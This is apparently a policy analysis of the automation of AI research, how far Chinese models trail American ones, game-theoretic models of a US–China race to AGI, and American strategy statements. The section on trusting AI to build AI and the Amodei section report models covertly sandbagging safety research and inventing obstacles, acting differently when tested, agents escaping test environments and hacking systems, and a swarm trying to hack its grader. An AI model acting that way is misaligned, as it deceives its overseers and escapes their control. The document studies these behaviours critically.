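In a software-driven intelligence explosion, AI improves faster and faster without more chips. This can happen once AI does all the research, because more efficient software lets the same chips do more of it. But ideas become harder to find, so progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of software efficiency.

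Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. To double efficiency again, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of efficiency makes the AI researchers work twice as fast, so the next one takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
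|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

Progress continues in all three cases but accelerates only in the last. In practice r would not stay constant. It could start above one and fall as the software approached the best that any algorithm can do, and the explosion would then slow.

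Ho and colleagues estimate a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, or about 2.6 doublings. If total research input doubled twice over the same year, r would be about 1.3, enough for an explosion, but if it doubled three times, r would be below 0.9, too low for one. It is hard to determine r because research input includes experiments as well as staff, and companies keep most of the details secret.

More recent evidence weakly supports an explosion. METR found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that full automation may be less than a year away, but regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

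### Whether a shortage of computing power would slow research

The main objection is that automated researchers would have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. A company could have a million of them and still train only a few large models at a time. If labour and computing power matter equally, as Cotra assumes, a hundred times as much labour would make research only ten times as fast.

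The same assumption makes an explosion harder to achieve. Doubling efficiency would double the labour of the AI researchers but leave the chips available for experiments unchanged, so research input would grow by a factor of only 1.4. Progress would keep accelerating only if each doubling of research input yielded more than two doublings of efficiency, instead of more than one. If labour could not replace experiments at all, extra researchers would soon contribute nothing.

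This is the best argument against a very fast intelligence explosion, but it probably overstates the obstacle. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute that many experiments need, and a better researcher can learn more from each one. However, some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, and researchers can find this out only by running experiments that use a lot of compute.

Defenders of a fast intelligence explosion also point out that little human work may remain once AI can write all the code. A reader commenting on Interconnects, an AI newsletter, suggests that people without AI help might then need about five years to build an AI that could automate the rest of AI research. A fivefold speed-up would cut that to one year, even if limited computing power prevented further acceleration.

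The best-known forecasts are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project. They calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. They now expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods give dates for this from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

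The range of dates understates the uncertainty because most of the methods rely on recent data from Anthropic, and several rely on METR's estimate of how much AI contributed. If that estimate is wrong, the forecasts that use it will all be wrong in the same direction. The group's own model also failed to predict the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The forecasters have possible explanations but have not firmly concluded what went wrong.

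### How far Chinese models are behind

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model (one that users can download and run themselves), was 93 days behind the best American models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured these gaps by how long open-weight models took to match earlier scores by closed ones.

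Estimates of the gap vary with the test. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, covers only cybersecurity. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind overall, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. For a government worried about a disabling cyberattack, Epoch's figure of 6-7 months is more relevant than an average across many subjects.

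It is also hard to tell whether the gap is shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one set of tests for every period, because each test reflects what mattered when it was designed. Two models may score the same on an old test simply because it is easy for both.

None of these figures directly measures the gap between the two countries. Amazon's model was almost three months behind Kimi, but this does not mean that the United States was behind China, since the leading American companies do not let people download their best models. Chinese companies may also have better models than they release, and some have plans for models that train themselves.

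Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that China's shortage of computing power might leave it uncompetitive even if it had the same models as the United States. This shortage matters especially for automated research, which needs chips to run both the AI researchers and their experiments.

### What the companies have not released

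The leading companies have better models than the ones they release. 机器之心 reports that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, scored 179.4 on the company's ability index, while unreleased models from September and November scored 181.8 and 186.3. So in early December, the public had no Anthropic model as good as the one the company was using internally in September.

Anthropic's best unreleased models gained 10.5 points between August and November, so the 6.9-point difference equals about two months of progress. Adding this to Raschka's three months would put the Chinese model about five months behind Anthropic's best. This figure is rough because it combines different scales and assumes that Kimi's developer has no better unreleased model.

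Unreleased models also change the apparent trend. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of released models could reflect a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, followed by progress at the old pace. That explanation does not fit the scores once internal models are included. A foreign government that watched only public releases could therefore be late to notice an acceleration, unless it had spies or other sources inside the companies.

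AI companies can also do more than the public with the same model. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, informally estimates that these companies use about 10,000 times as much computing power with their models as members of the public do. A company that can run thousands of copies of a model on a research problem has an advantage that comparisons of individual models don't measure.

### How a six-month lead could grow to five years

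Suppose two states have been making progress at the same pace, with one six months ahead. The leader automates its research and begins to move ten times as fast. Its rival reaches the same point six months later. By then the leader's lead has grown from six months' worth of progress at the old pace to five years' worth. With a twofold speed-up, the lead would be 12 months' worth.

The table shows the gap when the rival automates, measured in months of progress at the old pace. The 1.7 is Lifland and colleagues' estimate of AI's current effect at Anthropic.

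| Speed of the leader's research | Starting lead of 3 months | Starting lead of 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times the old pace | 5 months | 10 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 12 months |
| 10 times | 30 months | 60 months |

If the rival then also moves ten times as fast, the gap stops growing. The rival still reaches each new level six months after the leader, but those six months now contain five years of progress at the earlier pace. That is a large gap in AI, since ChatGPT did not exist five years before December 2026.

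A rival with fewer chips might not achieve the same speed. With only a fivefold speed-up, it would fall another 30 months of progress behind in the next half-year. Delaney argues that the size of the gap matters more than who crosses some threshold first, so a state that reached superintelligence a week before its rival would not automatically dominate it.

The example leaves out theft of the leader's model and the delay in turning research into weapons, both of which would help the rival. The gap would also shrink again if the leader's progress slowed as good ideas ran out. Even so, the calculation shows that a lead of a few months, which looks unimportant today, would not become very large with the speed-up METR has measured so far, but could if automated research is as fast as its proponents expect.

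### Evidence on trusting AI to build AI

A state that automated its research would probably rely on AI for much of its safety research too. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra did this work badly without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was presented as research to make AI more capable, but only about 10% when it was presented as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

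The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI accepts that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. The concealment is more worrying than the reluctance, because OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. In an automated laboratory, a similar bias could hold back safety research while work on more capable models continued at full speed, and the people in charge might conclude that the safety problems were just hard.

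This result comes from one model on one set of tasks, and it does not show that the model wanted power or had a long-term plan. Incidents outside the laboratory are stronger evidence that companies cannot always contain their systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. Both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. METR has also investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

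These incidents fall well short of a loss of control, since the companies found out what their agents had done and could still correct them. But an intelligence recursion would give more capable agents much greater access to the systems used to build their successors. The disclosed cases also cannot show how often such failures happen, because nobody outside the companies knows how many failures the companies have missed.

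More capable models might be more trustworthy. Kaplan reports an automated audit of four Claude models in which the larger ones misbehaved less, with the score for misaligned behaviour falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. But the largest model was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, and it may have behaved better only for that reason. Another way to check a model is to read the reasoning it writes before answering, but OpenAI found that models can do more without written reasoning as their loss falls.

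Companies rely on such checks to decide when automated research has become dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on the same policy and METR's figures.

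## Models and exercises of a race between two states

Test scores can measure a country's lead in AI, but predicting its rival's response usually takes game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A modeller gives each outcome of the race a number, called a payoff, and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. The payoffs are always assumptions, and the modeller uses them to work out how likely or how bad a catastrophe has to be before a state does better by holding back.

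### How competition lowers safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

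A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", e, so teams do not care who wins when e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, a team that cuts its safety a little is more likely to win, and the greater its enmity e, the more it gains by winning. But the cut also adds risk in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in n if there are n teams. Every team therefore sets its safety at µ/(en), where the two effects balance, or at 1 if that figure is above 1. With µ = 2 and an enmity of 1, two teams would take full precautions. Five teams would each set their safety at 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

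The chance of disaster depends on how much the teams know about each other. The table applies the model's formulas with µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's skill is known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's skill is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nobody's skill, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When everyone's skill is public, the most skilled team always wins, but a close rival forces it to cut its precautions to stay in front. Its safety level is then its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams cut their precautions then, and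 a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents.

If the United States and China are only months apart and each can follow the other's progress, the model implies that the leader will take large risks. This counts against Kreps's suggestion that a more open race could be safer. But the model holds enmity fixed, and in reality openness might reduce it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. The teams in their model also can't choose to stay out of the race, which is the choice that matters most to a government.

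### Whether to race at all

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models that choice for the United States and China in a series of games. The first is a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would be better off cooperating, which would bring the highest economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both choose sabotage.

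Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and wonder weapons, which raise the value of a breakthrough and the fear of missing it. Each addition makes competition and instability worse. The result changes only when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time from misuse, the spread of the technology, and AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Those risks can make it rational for the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation.

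Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, show where such a change occurs. In their model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. Each can keep to a baseline pace or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. The first to develop AGI gets A, and the other gets B from adopting it later. A country that keeps to the baseline pace against an accelerating rival still has a chance x of being first, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. One country's expected payoffs are:

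| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If c is larger, it is a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which both hold back and a worse one in which both accelerate. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, so the gain is 20. If c is 10, both countries accelerate. If c is 30, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

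The temptation depends on A − B, the difference in value between coming first and coming second, not on AGI's total value. A country that expects to adopt its rival's AGI quickly has little reason to race for it, even if AGI would transform its economy. Whether racing is rational therefore depends partly on whether a lead would last.

If its rival accelerates, however, a country always does better by accelerating too, because it incurs c either way. This holds however large the danger is, as long as a second racer doesn't add to it. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limits, along with the assumptions that both countries face the same payoffs and agree about the risks.

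### What changes when the race lasts for years

In many repeated games, players cooperate because each can punish the other later for cheating. This works less well for AGI, because its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore let AGI arrive in each round with a fixed probability, here called h. Until then, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI. If each country chooses a pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

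h/(1 − h) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

C is a country's payoff per round when both hold back, and F is its payoff when it accelerates alone. In the example above with a cost of 10, the figure in square brackets is also 10. For cooperation to hold, C must exceed F by about 1.1 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, by 10 if the chance is 50%, and by 90 if it is 90%. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI comes closer, which is a reason to negotiate early.

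Restraint probably wouldn't pay better in the meantime, since the developer with the best models can usually expect more customers and investment. F may well be larger than C. Abraham and colleagues also consider a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If AGI is far enough away, this works as long as mutual restraint pays more per round than mutual racing and each country can detect when the other has accelerated.

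Repetition can help in this model, whereas Root finds that it makes matters worse. An example from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) suggests one explanation for the difference. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting every day does not help them, because a dead man cannot retaliate. Similarly, the prospect of later punishment can restrain a state only if its victim would still be able to punish it, and a decisive strategic advantage would remove that ability.

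### A worked example

The following game is an illustration with invented numbers. Two states each choose to race or to hold back, and without a catastrophe the payoffs are:

- 10 for a state that races alone and wins
- 5 for each state if both hold back
- 0 for each state if both race, since they tie
- −10 for a state that holds back while its rival wins

A catastrophe gives both states −100. It has a probability of p if one state races and 2p if both do.

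If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5 and racing is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p, so racing is better only if p is below about 4.5%. If the rival races, holding back is worth −10 − 90p and racing is worth −200p, so racing is better only if p is below about 9.1%.

| p | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 | 5 | −4 | −11.8 |
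| 7% | 2.3 | 5 | −14 | −16.3 |
| 12% | −3.2 | 5 | −24 | −20.8 |

If each state that races adds a 2% risk of catastrophe, both race whatever they expect the other to do, and each gets a payoff of −4 instead of the 5 it would get if both held back. At 12%, each state holds back even if the other races, because joining in would double the risk. At 7%, each state's best choice is to do the same as the other.

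Between the two thresholds, holding back is the better choice for a state if it puts the chance that the other will also hold back above 2 − 22p. The required confidence is 90% when p is 5%, 46% when p is 7% and only 2% when p is 9%. Even unreliable inspections could therefore prevent a race in this range, except near the lower threshold, where only the most reliable would be enough.

The thresholds depend on the payoffs. If a catastrophe were ten times as bad, they would fall to about 0.5% and 1%. A government that gives great weight to human survival should therefore hold back even at a low risk.

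The result changes much more if a second racer adds no danger, so that the probability of a catastrophe is p whether one state races or both do. Against a racing rival, racing is then better than waiting by 10(1 − p), which no longer depends on how bad the catastrophe is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this argument in general terms. It contrasts an AGI race with a nuclear standoff, where waiting helps to preserve peace and a more destructive war is therefore a stronger reason to wait. According to the paper, waiting in an AGI race does nothing to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, so even an enormous one gives a state no reason to hold back.

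This is a serious objection to the hope that fear alone will stop a race, but its assumption is probably too strong. Two projects mean two chances to lose control of an AI, and the model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how a close rival can push the leader to cut its precautions. If one state's restraint makes the other even slightly more careful, the size of the catastrophe matters again. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also models a choice between racing and pausing, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence if the potential harm is great enough.

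### When a state would rather fight than fall behind

A state that expects to lose the race could attack before it is over. Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight, since war destroys part of what they are fighting over and some peaceful division would leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a state growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain once it has the power to demand a better one. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that several apparently different kinds of war have the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power.

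Consider a rising state and a declining one that are dividing something valuable, such as territory. The rising state would win a war today with probability w, but soon its chance will increase by Δ. War destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the winner takes what is left. If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − w)(1 − d). If it waits, the rising state will later insist on at least what it could win by force, (w + Δ)(1 − d), and the declining state will keep at most the rest. When states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state does better to attack now if

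Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy 20% of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to justify an early attack. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, because the chance of winning cannot change by more than 100 points. An all-out nuclear war would destroy far more than half of what either country values, so under this condition it would never be a rational way to stop a rival's AI project.

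MAIM relies on threats of limited attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might expect to keep a conflict limited if it used cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against datacentres and chip factories. Such an attack would destroy much less than a full-scale war, so a smaller shift in power could justify it. But the condition assumes that the war settles the dispute permanently. A country that lost some datacentres could rebuild them and might also retaliate, so the attacker would risk a much larger war to gain time.

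The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. While the balance of power is changing, the rising state can make concessions to avoid a war. Over thirty years, those concessions could be worth more to the declining state than a war. If automated research changed the balance in six months, the rising state would have almost no time to make them, and its promise to share the benefits later would be worth little because nobody could enforce it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a state close to superintelligence and concludes that the commitment problem contributes to a significant risk of preemptive war.

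An advantage from striking first can have the same effect. Suppose each side would win 60% of the wars it started but only 40% of those its rival started. If war would destroy less than about 17% of the prize, no peaceful division would give both sides as much as they could expect from attacking. AI would make this problem worse if it gave a large advantage to whichever side launched a cyberattack first.

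Powell also examines bargains over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights. A concession need not lead to war if it strengthens the other side only slightly, even when further demands will follow. A concession that suddenly makes the other side much stronger is much more dangerous. Giving up computing power could have either effect. States can bargain over chips without much danger if each extra chip makes a country only a little stronger. But if a certain number of chips is enough to start an intelligence recursion, states would have reason to fight over the last few needed to reach that number.

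All these calculations depend on the shift in power that leaders expect, so a false belief in a decisive advantage could be enough to cause an attack. A crisis over another issue could also lead to an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

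Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would be decisive, since otherwise there would be no reason to race, and examine what else follows. One consequence is that a well-informed rival has reason to attack. The rival would lack that reason only if it did not understand the stakes, could not see the project or expected to win the race itself. A rival that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, so there would be no need to beat it. A project of this size would be very hard to hide. And if both sides expect to win, the race is too close to leave time for safety.

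Better security does not solve the problem. It can stop a rival from stealing the leader's research and easily keeping pace, which would waste the leader's effort, but an attack may then be the rival's only way to avoid defeat.

Katzke and Futerman argue that even if nobody attacks and the builder keeps control of its AI, a system that could defeat any foreign army could also overpower the institutions of the country that built it. A few people in a company, a project or a security agency would control the system, which would make a coup much easier. They conclude that an American project to save democracy from a Chinese superintelligence could end democracy in the United States. This danger is easy to overlook in a model that treats each state as a single player, because most citizens could be worse off even if their state won the race.

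They describe the resulting game as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the intended order clear.) With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. They infer that inspections could be far from perfect and still work.

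That inference depends on the payoff for racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would not race, and at 10 or above, any doubt would make racing the better choice. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think a lone racer would do badly, but do not calculate how badly.

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, reaches a similar conclusion by revising a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a race increases several kinds of catastrophic risk. They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead may not bring decisive power.

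The claim that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy is true only of strict dominance. Against a rival that holds back, racing and holding back are both worth 3, and against a rival that races, racing is worth 1 and holding back 0. A state with these payoffs therefore never does worse by racing than by holding back. The argument works if racing alone is worth even slightly less than mutual restraint, and enforcing an agreement could make it so by penalizing whoever breaks it.

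The reasons behind the numbers are stronger than the numbers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five dangers:

- misaligned AI that takes power
- misuse by the people who control AGI
- preventive war
- a series of disruptions that adds up to collapse
- a gradual handover of decisions to AI

Technical work on making AI follow its makers' intentions would remove only the first of these risks. The others need laws, institutions and agreements, which take more time than a race allows. Much safety research would also lose its value, because a test that reveals a dangerous model is useful only if the developer is in a position to stop.

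### Why leaders might race anyway

A leader can accept all these arguments and still race if the risk seems small enough. In the worked example, racing is the best choice for any government that puts p at 1%. Katzke and Futerman argue that the speed of a race makes loss of control more likely, but take no position on how likely it is. Their argument is consistent with a probability of 3% or 30%, which would lead to opposite decisions.

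Evidence is unlikely to settle the question in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody can test decisively how hard it is to control such systems before the systems exist. Until then, leaders will rely on advisers who disagree, some of whom will work for companies that profit from going ahead.

One optimistic government may be enough to start a race. Suppose that one state thinks p is 2% and its rival thinks it is 7%. The first will race whatever the other does. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but it knows the first will not hold back, so it races too. Agreement about the danger can therefore matter as much as the danger itself, which is one reason for rivals to share safety research.

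A government might also race because it is sure that its rival will. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, but considers such certainty unrealistic. A state that starts racing gives its rival a reason to follow, so a mistaken belief that a race is under way can start one. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no race to AGI under way, citing relatively little government investment in the most advanced AI and the number of models that companies released openly. Companies have sped up a great deal since then, but competition between companies does not commit their governments to a race.

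### How players behaved in RAND's exercises

Exercises offer some evidence of how people weigh these arguments under pressure. In RAND's Day After AGI series, participants advise the American president during a crisis. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the meeting, and participants discuss options their staffs have prepared.

Predd and colleagues describe six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The scenario begins with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

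Participants' advice depended on whether they thought China's timetable was realistic and whether they thought the company really had AGI. They wanted the government to be able to judge such claims for itself. Many favoured more investment and looser energy regulations to help American companies. Participants also identified ways to give those companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

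They disagreed most about which danger was greater. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American progress or slowing China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. This split fits the models if some of them thought the risk of catastrophe was low and others thought it was high. The more aggressive plans appealed to believers in a first-mover advantage, but they could have undermined stability with China and would have required bypassing normal government procedures.

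Six runs of one scenario are weak evidence. Participants were told that China was racing, and the Chinese programme was scripted, so the exercises could not test whether China would have accepted an offer of restraint. Participants also do not face voters, generals or company executives after the meeting, and they lose nothing if their advice is wrong. The exercises are better evidence of what officials would need to know, because participants kept encountering the same unanswered questions.

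Katzke and Futerman cite a different war game, by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which players who fell behind in the race regularly turned to direct military conflict. This behaviour fits the preventive-war condition. But ordering an attack is much easier in a game than in a real crisis, where the other side has nuclear weapons.

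## What American strategy writing says

A president can order federal agencies to pursue an AI policy, but most American writing about superintelligence comes from people who can only try to persuade the government. The table shows how much force different kinds of text have.

| Kind of text | Legal force | How it can still matter |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Binds federal agencies until a president revokes it | Tells companies and other governments what the president wants |
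| Administration's action plan | Little by itself, since agencies need powers and money to carry it out | Sets their priorities |
| President's remarks | None | Officials and foreign governments may act on them |
| Voluntary accord with companies | None | Companies that break it risk embarrassment |
| Advisory commission's report | None, since Congress can ignore it | Gives members of Congress ready-made proposals |
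| Think-tank report | None | Its authors may later work in government |
| Company leader's essay | None | The company can adopt the policy itself |

### Calls for a race to AGI

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* appeared in June 2024 and found many readers in Washington. As the AI news site Transformer recounts in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he expected China's leaders to recognize the importance of AGI and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on computing power and energy. His main concern was dominance, but he also took loss of control seriously. He saw an American lead as part of the solution, because a country far enough ahead could give up some of its lead to work on safety.

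Aschenbrenner soon started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and datacentres, so he profits if others act on his advice. Much of the spending has followed. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, reports in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend trillions of dollars on AI infrastructure.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to achieve AGI before China, which made this too a proposal about dominance. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* notes that the Stargate project followed two months later, with $500 billion for AI infrastructure and energy. But that money was private, which leaves companies to decide when to automate their research, whereas the government controlled the work in the original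 Manhattan Project.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, gave catastrophe as much weight as strategic dominance. Beall (2025) testified to a House committee that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". He wanted the United States to out-compete China commercially and militarily, but also proposed a narrow dialogue with China on superintelligence, and perhaps a treaty if the two countries could verify it. To do both, governments would have to separate the commercial race from the race to superintelligence, which would be hard.

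### What the administration means by dominance

In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order making it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Turkel, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, quotes a presidential order on the need for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The term AGI does not appear in either phrase.

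The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The administration proposed to remove regulations, speed up datacentre construction, discourage state AI laws and buy more AI for the government, especially the Defense Department. It also proposed research on controlling AI systems and tests for national security risks, but these supported the main aim of winning the race.

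David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that victory in the AI race would mean "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as harmful and "effectively proven wrong". On this view, dominance is closer to a large market share than to a decisive strategic advantage from building superintelligence first. That helps explain why the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China its second most powerful chip. If the administration had expected the first superintelligence to settle the contest, it would have had little reason to help China build one.

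Trump's own language became much stronger in 2026. On 13 September, a day after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he accepted some need for regulation but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He said AI would do far more good than harm, and that winning would help with the risks.

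Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that US documents would call AI "super intelligence", and he promised to encourage the technology instead of reining it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). He also rejected what he called "globalist" control of AI (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). That week he said the winner of the AI race would gain a decisive global advantage (Innocent, 2026, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*).

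The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced an executive order to make the change of name official. In American documents, "super intelligence" can now mean any AI system, including an ordinary chatbot. An official promise to lead the world in super intelligence therefore does not show that the government has a programme to build AI vastly better than people.

On the same day, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord addresses safety but creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

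Trump's statements give dominance much more weight than catastrophe. By early October he was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although his administration had just taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. His remarks are therefore an imperfect guide to what his officials do. They could still alarm foreign governments, which have to decide whether he means it when he talks about a decisive advantage.

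Leaders in Congress mention both dangers but have not passed laws to address either. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" and said losing the edge to China would threaten national security. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted action to slow AI development. Neither proposed concrete steps in September, and even narrow attempts to regulate AI had failed in Congress over the years.

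### Amodei's case for slowing down and staying ahead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had long argued for an American lead. In 2024 he proposed an "entente strategy", in which democracies would develop AI quickly and deny their rivals advanced chips. Authoritarian countries could then either become democracies and share in the economic benefits, or face a much stronger alliance. In January 2025 he co-wrote *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) in The Wall Street Journal, arguing that the incoming administration could establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world".

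In September 2026, Amodei added that companies were moving too fast. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

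His plan has three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check safety work and report incidents.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

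Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. It cannot take the other two alone.

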